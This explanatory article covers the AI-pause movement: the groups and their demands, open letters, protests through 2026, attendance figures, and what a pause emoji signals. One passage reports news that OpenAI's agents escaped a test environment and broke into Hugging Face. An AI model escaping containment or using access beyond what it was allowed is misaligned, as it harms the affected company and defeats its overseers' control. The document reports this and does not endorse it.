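# Public support for an AI pause: why people declare it and how others react

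## What is an AI pause, and who is asking for one?

An AI pause is a halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Since 2023 a growing number of people have publicly asked for one. They sign letters, march on the offices of AI companies and put a pause-button symbol beside their names online. A few have gone on hunger strike. They address the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments that could restrain those companies. Many supporters fear that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Others care more about jobs, surveillance or data centres. Demands for a pause differ widely, and a person who supports one may well reject another.

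Training is how an AI system acquires its abilities. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and runs huge quantities of text and other data through it. After each batch, software adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the network's output closer to what the developer wants. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it. Training one of the most advanced models can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Answering one user's question afterwards takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

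Supporters want to pause training because the systems they fear most do not exist yet. A pause would prevent their development while letting people keep using existing systems. Regulators can also measure the computing power used in training. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the most capable models need far more of it than others, so a rule based on computing power can single them out. But PauseAI (2024), one of the main campaign groups, acknowledges in its proposal that new techniques for running a finished model can also drastically change what it can do.

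### The groups and their demands

The campaign began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014. Two months later in Utrecht, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI, an international network of volunteers and national chapters, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by its founder, Holly Elmore. Stop AI describes itself in its proposal as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, organises marches on company offices in San Francisco. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, drafts international agreements to halt AI development. A newer group, Irreplaceable, called a national walkout in the United States for 20 October 2026.

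| Demand | Who must stop | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt (open letter, 2023) | All AI labs, voluntarily at first | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time |
| PauseAI's proposal | Developers in every country, under a treaty | Training of powerful general models, and release of dangerous ones | Open | Proof of safety, plus democratic control |
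| Conditional pause (Stop the AI Race) | Every major lab, if the others do | Frontier model development | Unstated | Unstated |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (2025) | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Open | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public consent |
| Shutdown (Yudkowsky, 2023) | Everyone, armies included | Large training runs and the computer clusters behind them | Indefinitely | No stated condition |
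| Freeze (October 2026) | AI companies | New AI development | Open | Public say and stronger safeguards; wording varies |

Only the open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), sets a length for the pause. Its signatories asked for a "public and verifiable" six-month halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, or pause by law. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter does not specify what should happen if the protocols are not ready after six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of an early debate about pausing, distinguishes a "simple pause" from a "regulatory pause" that lasts until society has finished its political and social preparations. Most later demands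 have moved toward a regulatory pause.

PauseAI's proposal is the most detailed of them. It calls for an international agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, with one billion parameters as the example. It would also approve releases, after testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. Above a second, much higher line, a developer could train a general model only if it could guarantee the model's safety. A model crosses that line if it meets any one of three tests:

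- it has more than 10^12 parameters, a thousand times the size at which approval begins;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic);
- its developer expects it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI (2025) revised its proposal in February 2025, replacing the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Companies have long since released models that score higher, so the proposal, read literally, would stop the training of systems weaker than some already in use. It does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

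PauseAI has described the conditions for ending the pause in more than one way. In *Mitigating pause failures*, development would resume when "provably safe" AI becomes possible. In a 2026 campaign text, the group asks builders to prove their case to independent evaluators, which could be an easier test, depending on what the evaluators accept. Its proposal also requires democratic control. There the group acknowledges that the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend, may have no solution. In that case, it holds that such training should never be legal, which would make the pause permanent.

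PauseAI wants individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where most leading developers are. But the group says in its *Theory of Change* that it does not expect any single company or country to pause, because one that stopped alone would lose money and power to rivals. It therefore wants a treaty. In the 2025 version of its proposal, PauseAI describes both the United States and China as crucial to the treaty and calls for a process that no single country can veto. PauseAI US also seeks a treaty, and Elmore writes in *Pause World* that even a bilateral agreement between the two countries would be better than the present race.

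Stop the AI Race starts with the companies instead. Its single demand, as quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), is that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". This is a conditional pause, a developer's promise to stop if its main competitors credibly stop too. A company that makes this promise doesn't have to stop anything immediately, and it gives up very little if it is sure its rivals will refuse. Trazzi replies that the promises come first and the means of enforcing them follow. Once everyone has agreed, he told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, "I think we can enforce this".

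The narrowness of the demand attracts some people. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march because it had an actual objective that companies could conceivably meet, and says he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. But the demand also leaves gaps, and SFist (2026) complained that the group had not made explicit what anyone would accomplish during a pause. By July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, the organisers had a fuller account in which existing systems stay in use, researchers move to narrow applications and safety work, and an international agreement covers Chinese developers as well. "Conditional" also has a second meaning in this debate. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, countries would agree to pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, whatever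 competitors had promised.

A ban, unlike a pause, forbids one kind of AI system and may leave the rest of AI development alone. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and presents the statement as an alternative to slowing AI development. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Stop AI, by contrast, wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human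 AI.

It is hard to say which training runs any such ban would cover, because developers can't be certain in advance how capable their next model will be, and definitions of superintelligence vary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a lower bar than the institute does. It includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill avoids part of the problem by combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place.

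Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, that a six-month pause was far too short. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Humanity would also have to succeed on the first attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He therefore asked for a moratorium that is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries. States would close the large computer clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold (the chips on which developers train AI) and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Readers on the Effective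 Altruism Forum disagreed about the airstrikes. Some thought that enforcing any serious arms treaty involves such threats, while others objected to threatening countries that had never signed.

MIRI's staff have since described how an international agreement could bring about the shutdown. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training, with arms-control agreements as the precedent. According to David Abecassis's summary, the team's example agreement would go beyond limits on computing power and also restrict certain kinds of AI research. Some supporters prefer to postpone the question of what comes after a stop. *What happens after we stop AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, leaves it for everyone to decide once the stop is in place.

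"Freeze" is the newest and loosest of the terms. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* borrows it from the nuclear freeze campaign, which drew about a million people to Central Park in 1982. The walkout's partners include a nurses' union, climate groups, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Local reports differ on what would end the freeze. In Florida, the organisers wanted a public say, a share in AI's economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. In Colorado, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organiser who also wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. None of these reports gives a technical threshold, so it is unclear whether a company could still train a small model under a freeze.

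### Checking that everyone has stopped

Supporters think that inspectors could verify a pause by tracking chips, because a frontier training run needs many advanced processors, which come from a highly centralised supply chain, and a lot of electricity. PauseAI lists possible methods: tracking GPUs, chips that report their own location or activity, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, financial intelligence, and incentives for whistleblowers. The main doubt is whether a dangerous system will always need so much hardware. As chips and algorithms improve, PauseAI itself expects that someone could eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. Its suggested remedies, limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving chips, would affect far more than a few AI companies. The tools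 for managing AI development are not ready even now, while training still needs so much hardware. In July 2026 staff and executives of leading AI companies signed a letter stating, as Fortune (2026) reports, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter, which does not itself call for a pause, as a request for the ability to brake if needed.

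### How people show their support

The forms of public support are listed below, from those that require the least personal sacrifice to those that require the most. The order is approximate, since an employee of an AI company can sacrifice more by signing a statement than a student does by marching.

1. Signing a letter or statement. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures under the 2023 letter and 134,015 under the Statement on Superintelligence.
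2. Adding the pause emoji, ⏸️, to a profile name, where it appears beside everything the person posts.
3. Volunteering for a campaign group.
4. Joining a march, or walking out of class or work.
5. Disrupting an event. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* follows members of Pull the Plug, a British group, who unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room.
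6. Giving up paid work, as Meindertsma did when he put his job on hold to start PauseAI.
7. Risking prosecution. Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, was awaiting trial in September 2025 for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters.
8. Going on hunger strike. That same month Reichstadter was living on water, electrolytes and multivitamins outside Anthropic's offices, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, and Trazzi had begun a strike of his own outside Google DeepMind in London.

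## How did an open letter become a street movement?

The campaign began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Street protests began within months but stayed very small for more than two years. The first march to draw a few hundred people took place in London in February 2026.

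### The letter of March 2023

The letter's signatories asked whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda and automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones". They also asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. People worried about work could therefore sign alongside people worried about a machine takeover. The letter does not use the word "extinction". The signatories did agree that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

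The signatories also cited OpenAI's own statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. They agreed with the company and added, "That point is now." Their precedents for stopping were human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other organism more dangerous in order to study it.

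Besides safety protocols, the signatories wanted developers to use the six months to help governments create new regulators, track large computer clusters, mark synthetic content, settle who pays for harm, and fund safety research. Few legislatures could have done all of that in half a year. The institute published its policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks into that period.

Many readers took the letter as a demand to stop AI research altogether. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that it meant to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The FAQs include a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A signature is therefore weaker evidence that someone agreed with the institute's reading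 of the letter than that they agreed with the letter itself.

Anyone could sign the letter, and some of the early signatures were false. The Future of Life Institute still gives an email address on the letter's page for people who believe their name is there by mistake. The total may include other false signatures that nobody has corrected.

The letter's six months ended on 22 September 2023 without any major lab announcing a pause or any government imposing one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", but he was describing OpenAI's existing plans. He also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where a pause was necessary. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute observed that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure to train still larger systems.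 OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk had signed the letter but started his own AI company, xAI, and in 2026 protesters marched on its office as well.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree with it than with a long letter.

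More than a hundred professors of AI signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran the companies that a pause would have affected most. Bill Gates also signed, although he had declined to sign the March letter, saying he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges".

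The signatories of the May statement did not have to stop anything, because it contains no request for a pause. It names extinction as a risk but leaves open what anyone should do about it, whereas the March signatories had demanded a halt without mentioning extinction. Campaigners have since used the May statement to argue for the halt demanded in March. When PauseAI (2026) announced a march in London almost three years later, it pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a warning of severe risk. A protester accused of scaremongering outside one of those companies can usefully point to its chief executive's signature, though the signature does not show that the executive thinks a pause is the right remedy.

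### Small protests in many countries

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the same month as the statement. Its first public action was a protest outside the Brussels lobbying office of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The group then timed protests to the international AI summits. In November 2023, its members protested outside Bletchley Park, the English country house where the British government held the first AI Safety Summit. In May 2024, before the next summit, in Seoul, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Volunteers in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined another round in February 2025, for the French summit. Protesters also gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in February 2024.

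The protests of May 2024 were probably small everywhere, though the number of countries can make them seem larger. PauseAI gives no attendance figures for any of these events. Its British chapter says that London has consistently had larger protests than any other city, but that the chapter had never drawn fifty people to one before the summer of 2025.

In June 2025 about sixty people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, in what PauseAI then called its biggest protest yet. Their demand was narrower than usual. They wanted Google to keep an earlier promise about safety testing, which it had not done when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. That month PauseAI also held its first training conference, PauseCon, for about sixty volunteers. Several guest speakers came from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, writers and organisers who work on severe risks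 from advanced AI. One of them was Leahy, who had signed the 2023 letter at its launch.

Nobody appears to have surveyed these early crowds, so the evidence about who came is indirect, and much of it concerns the organisers. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI Global, is a mathematician and deep learning engineer, and Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, is an AI safety researcher. Trazzi has a similar background. The British chapter reports that a large share of its members had never campaigned before. This suggests that people came to protest through their interest in AI, whereas most protest movements can recruit people who have marched for other causes.

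Some of those people wanted stronger tactics. Reichstadter of Stop AI had met the activist Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both were interested in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes their meeting and reports that Reichstadter's hunger strike lasted thirty days.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched another appeal for signatures, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence of thirty words calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, it has no time limit, no named model as a threshold and no page of policies. It therefore gave signatories much less to disagree about and companies much less to comply with.

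More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. The count is now more than four times that of the 2023 letter.

The newer list is also more varied. Most of the best-known signatories in 2023 were researchers, executives and technology investors. Hinton and Bengio signed again in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), put Prince Harry first. Hardin lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right, as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman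 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; a papal adviser on AI; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and the musician will.i.am.

The signatories did not all understand the sentence in the same way. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. Most signatories could support either reading without joining a campaign group, and the institute did not ask them to march.

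### The marches of 2026

The crowds grew in 2026, when pause campaigners began protesting alongside other groups. On 28 February, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI's British chapter organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with harms from existing AI products, and the two groups turned out in roughly equal numbers. Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise also took part.

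The speakers presented the marchers' differences as a strength. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," and listing their concerns, from safety and labour to art and human dignity. Several marchers thought most uses of AI were frivolous. A musician named Andy proposed a licensing scheme under which the authorities would permit only legitimate uses, an idea that has little to do with how powerful the next model is. Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears in small groups, and the organisers welcomed disagreement.

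Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account of the march, describes people she met who worried about the energy and water that data centres use, and teachers, artists and programmers who worried about their livelihoods. A lawyer who was passing by walked alongside her and asked what the marchers were afraid of. He told her that he used AI every day to draft documents and that it sometimes wrote better than he did.

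Three weeks later in San Francisco, Stop the AI Race held its first large march, from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI. Nearly 200 people came, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. This crowd was closer to the industry. According to Futurism, it included former technology workers, researchers, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a campaign against using ChatGPT. Their reasons were also closer to those of PauseAI's founders. Trazzi told reporters he feared AI systems that could automate AI research and improve themselves, and said the companies' own leaders admitted the danger.

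On Saturday 11 July the group returned with a broader coalition. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), an on-the-scene report for the local news site Mission Local, describes "hundreds" of people marching from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to rf-news' *San Francisco*, police closed streets for the march and there were no clashes. It names PauseAI, Stop AI, QuitGPT, AI Action and Evitable among the groups involved. Extinction was still a theme on the placards, but marchers also complained about rising rents, environmental damage and layoffs at local technology companies. Members of the AI safety community were still taking part, including Aleesa Carbo, a student with a fellowship at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Hindustan Times reports that she supported the technology's potential but worried about the pace of a race among companies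 whose own researchers don't fully understand their models.

Later that month, news broke that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a single week, 681 people signed up and PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. These figures come from a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits them to the Guardian. Given the timing, the news probably caused the increase, though signing up on a website takes a minute and many of the 681 may never attend anything. The srednja.hr article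 adds that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia.

A march in San Francisco soon illustrated the gap between the number of people who sign up and the number who turn up. On Thursday 17 September, nine days after Coxon made his resignation public, Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic's offices, next to a technology conference with around 43,000 visitors. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that the station KTVU counted about two dozen protesters. They had more demands than in the spring. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), they urged employees of both companies to quit and ended at City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency.

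### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

The walkout of 20 October was the first large protest for a halt led by groups from outside the AI debate. Irreplaceable had existed only since August. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions who wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and obtain federal legislation.

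Irreplaceable lists eighteen partner organisations. Besides the nurses' union and climate groups already mentioned, they include Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and Schools Drop ICE, which opposes immigration enforcement. Most are progressive groups with established causes of their own. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list.

The older argument about extinction remained, but its role changed. Irreplaceable opened its appeal with quotations from people inside the industry, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The organisers' own list of grievances starts with AI companies "stealing our work", destroying jobs, damaging the climate and watching communities. The insiders' fears served as evidence that the companies were reckless, while the harms that the partner groups already campaigned against gave people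 a reason to walk out.

Local events followed the same pattern. Outside OpenAI in San Francisco, protesters carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Genevieve Morrison, an environmental engineering student, organised the event at the Colorado School of Mines. She told Denver7 that classmates who had studied computing for four years were entering a job market where employers did not seem to want them. Students who used AI to cheat also annoyed her.

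Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from at least seven universities, including MIT and Harvard, to gather at the State House in Boston. The station's coverage on the day, *From classrooms to State House* (2026), reported only that "some students" had left their classes at universities such as Northeastern. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association spoke there and demanded "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens", which a teachers' union could want whether or not anyone trains a more powerful model.

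But the original concern still brought people onto the streets. In November, hundreds of people joined another London march by PauseAI's British chapter, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The three marchers it quotes, aged 24, 33 and 60, all spoke about human extinction. One of them, Chris, called the cybersecurity risks of AI important but separate, and wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. Three interviews are a small sample, but they suggest that the two strands now draw somewhat different people, with a broad progressive coalition in the United States and a core in Britain that still marches mainly because it fears superintelligence.

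### How many people came?

Most of the available figures come from organisers or from reporters' estimates, and for the larger marches they disagree.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Attendance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft's lobbying office | PauseAI | No figure | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | No figure | |
| February 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI | No figure | |
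| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | No figure | |
| February 2025 | Several countries | PauseAI | No figure | |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300 | PauseAI, an organiser |
| | | | About 300 at the peak | Estimate in Transformer |
| | | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
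| | | | "Thousands" | A marcher, for Extinction Rebellion UK |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | "Hundreds" | Hunter, at the march |
| | | | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, via Hindustan Times |
| | | | About 350 | rf-news, basis unknown |
| | | | About 400 | Financial Express, basis unknown |
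| September 2026 | Paris, London, Berlin | PauseAI | No figure | |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | KTVU, in Torrez |
| | | | "Dozens" | Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

The claim that "thousands" marched in London in February is almost certainly wrong. PauseAI had an incentive to report a large crowd, yet its own press release gives just over 300. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is compatible with that, because it includes people who came only for the assembly afterwards. The size of the July march in San Francisco is harder to determine. It would have been hardly bigger than the March one if 200 people came, but twice as big if 400 did.

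PauseAI's British chapter says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. It grew faster between June 2025 and February 2026, from about 60 to about 300. But half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug, so much of the increase came from an alliance. If attendance had kept doubling every seven months, about 700 people would have marched in November, but a report that "hundreds" marched is too vague to show whether they did.

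San Francisco's protests showed no such steady growth. The two smallest of the year, in September and October, came after the most alarming news. Both were on working days, while the larger marches in London in February and San Francisco in July were on Saturdays, which may explain part of the difference.

The national walkout may still have been the biggest of these protests. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying the broadcaster France 24, reports protests in more than fifty cities. If the two dozen people outside OpenAI were typical, roughly 1,200 took part across the country, several times as many as in London in February. That estimate is very rough, since a campus walkout in Boston could easily have been larger than a weekday rally in San Francisco, and some other sites may have had only a handful of people.

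## What does a pause emoji on a profile tell other people?

It takes a few seconds to add the pause emoji, ⏸️, to a display name, which a social network shows above each of a person's posts. On Bluesky, a network similar to X, PauseAI US (2025) writes its name as "PauseAI US ⏸️". EA Forum's *PauseAI*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), listed the group's founder as "Holly Elmore ⏸️ 🔸" in about January 2025. The same page listed Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British chapter, without the emoji, so not all leading campaigners use it.

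It is unclear who began the practice, or whether any group asked its supporters to adopt it. The forum page is little help in dating the practice, because forums usually show an author's current name even on old posts.

The emoji also doesn't show how long a pause someone wants, which could be six months or fifty years. People who pause music normally expect to resume it. Elmore took the word from the Future of Life Institute's six-month letter, although she says that PauseAI has always wanted an indefinite pause. The stop button, ⏹️, would suit people who want development to end permanently, but it is unclear whether any of them use it that way.

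### A mark beside every post

Someone who puts a pause symbol in their display name shows it to every reader of every post, whatever the subject, whereas few people will check the names on an open letter. In June 2025, the symbol appeared beside PauseAI US's appeal to New Yorkers to phone their governor in support of the RAISE Act, a state bill to make the largest AI developers have a safety plan. The bill would not have paused anything. When the group reposts someone else's message, the words "Reposted by PauseAI US ⏸️" appear above it, whether or not the writer wants a pause.

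Some people dislike this kind of display even when they support the cause. The orange diamond in Elmore's name comes from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities and suggested that those who had done so add 🔸 to their usernames. Jeff Kaufman has taken the pledge, publishes a list of his donations and sits on the board of the organisation's American branch, but in *Signaling with small orange diamonds* he explains why he hesitated to add the diamond. He worried that any emoji in his name would make him look like "a very online person". It also seemed intrusive to bring his giving into conversations about something else. He had other causes too, such as housebuilding and immigration, and did not want a symbol for each. He decided to use the diamond only on the EA Forum, where he knew how readers would take it.

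An AI researcher who uses X has less control over who sees a pause emoji. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), researchers use the site to follow new papers, model releases, hiring moves and technical arguments. A researcher who adds the emoji to their profile there shows it to colleagues, opponents and perhaps a future employer, even when posting about a software bug.

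### The rival label, e/acc

Supporters of faster development have their own profile mark, "e/acc". It is short for effective accelerationism, an online movement whose main texts go back to July 2022, eight months before the pause letter. In *E/acc rising*, an essay from late 2023, Michelle Santiago Cortés reports that the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had put the label in their bios or display names. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor, told her he had seen it on more and more profiles that year. Many of its users were neither founders nor investors, and she suspects they hoped to be grouped with those who were.

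She also cites Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory and compares such labels to naming one's university in a bio. He says people want others to associate them with something larger that reflects well on them. He adds that e/acc lets people in technology claim that they are doing good and that they have "a common enemy", people who worry about AI. Bashir was less impressed, and said that people can have opinions without turning each one into a label.

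Anyone can add either mark to a profile, but the likely consequences differ. A founder seeking money from an accelerationist investor may benefit from showing e/acc, sincerely or not, while someone who wants a job at an AI company has no comparable reason to show ⏸️. The accelerationists' labels also made finer distinctions, with at least seven variants by the end of 2023, whereas the various kinds of pause supporter seem to share one symbol.

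### What researchers have found in profiles

Researchers do not appear to have counted pause emojis or tested how readers react to them, so any claim about their effect is inferred from studies of other labels. The most useful of these studies is about political words in Twitter bios, the self-descriptions of up to 160 characters on users' profiles. In *Using Twitter Bios to Measure Changes in Self-Identity*, Rogers and Jones (2021) collected a random 1% of public tweets from March 2015 onwards and kept each author's bio. They included only accounts set to English and an American time zone, which left about ten million users a year from 2015 to 2018. About 3.5 million of those users appeared in all four years.

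They then searched the bios for thirteen explicit political identities, such as "liberal", "conservative" and "Republican", and thirteen indirect signs, such as "MAGA", "BLM" and "feminist". For every 10,000 users, the number with an explicit term rose from 41 to 77 in three years, and the number with an indirect one rose from 33 to 86. Religious terms rose only slightly, from 65 to 69, while artistic ones rose by about a tenth and sporting ones fell slightly. The two researchers read a sample of 200 matching bios and found that 96% used the term in a clearly political sense.

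The change came partly from new users, who were more political than the people they joined or replaced, and partly from users who appeared in all four years and became more political. Fewer than 1% of the bios in 2018 contained an explicit political term. The sample leaves out people who read tweets without writing any, and Twitter's users were younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. Rogers and Jones acknowledge that they chose the words by judgement. A user who had swapped an older slogan for one on their list would look newly political.

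Other countries followed the same trend. *Building the Ipseome* (2026), by one of the same two researchers, reports that self-descriptions became more political in 30 of the 32 countries with enough data. *LGBTQ Visibility Measured Consistently and Persistently in US Twitter Bios* (Jones and Cisternino, 2024) is the closest study to the pause emoji because it counted an emoji as well as words. It found that the rainbow flag became more common in American bios between 2012 and 2023, with a jump every June, during Pride Month. PauseAI gained volunteers after alarming news in 2026, and pause emojis may have spread then too, but someone would have to count them to know.

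A pause emoji is also easy to remove. *Bumper Stickers on the Twitter Highway* found that users are more likely to change their display names and bios than their locations or account handles. But Rogers and Jones found that the average user rewrote the bio only about once a year, so someone who added a pause emoji during a week of bad news might still display it long after losing interest.

### How much should one emoji change a reader's mind?

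A costly signal is informative because it has a drawback that people who don't mean it would rarely accept. The orange diamond is close to a costly signal. Adding it is free, but anyone who shows it claims to have made an expensive pledge, and Kaufman compares it to a wedding ring. The pause emoji doesn't represent a pledge, but it can still be a costly signal where showing it puts off friends or employers.

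How strongly a pause emoji suggests firm support depends on the consequences of showing it, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees firmly back a pause. The other 700 include people who would prefer milder regulation, and a few of them might add the emoji to please a friend or because it is fashionable. If showing it has no consequences, perhaps 40% of the backers and 10% of the others do so, which makes 120 backers and 70 others. A colleague who knows nothing else about a person would start with a 30% chance that they firmly back a pause, and should raise it to 63% (120 out of 190) after seeing the emoji.

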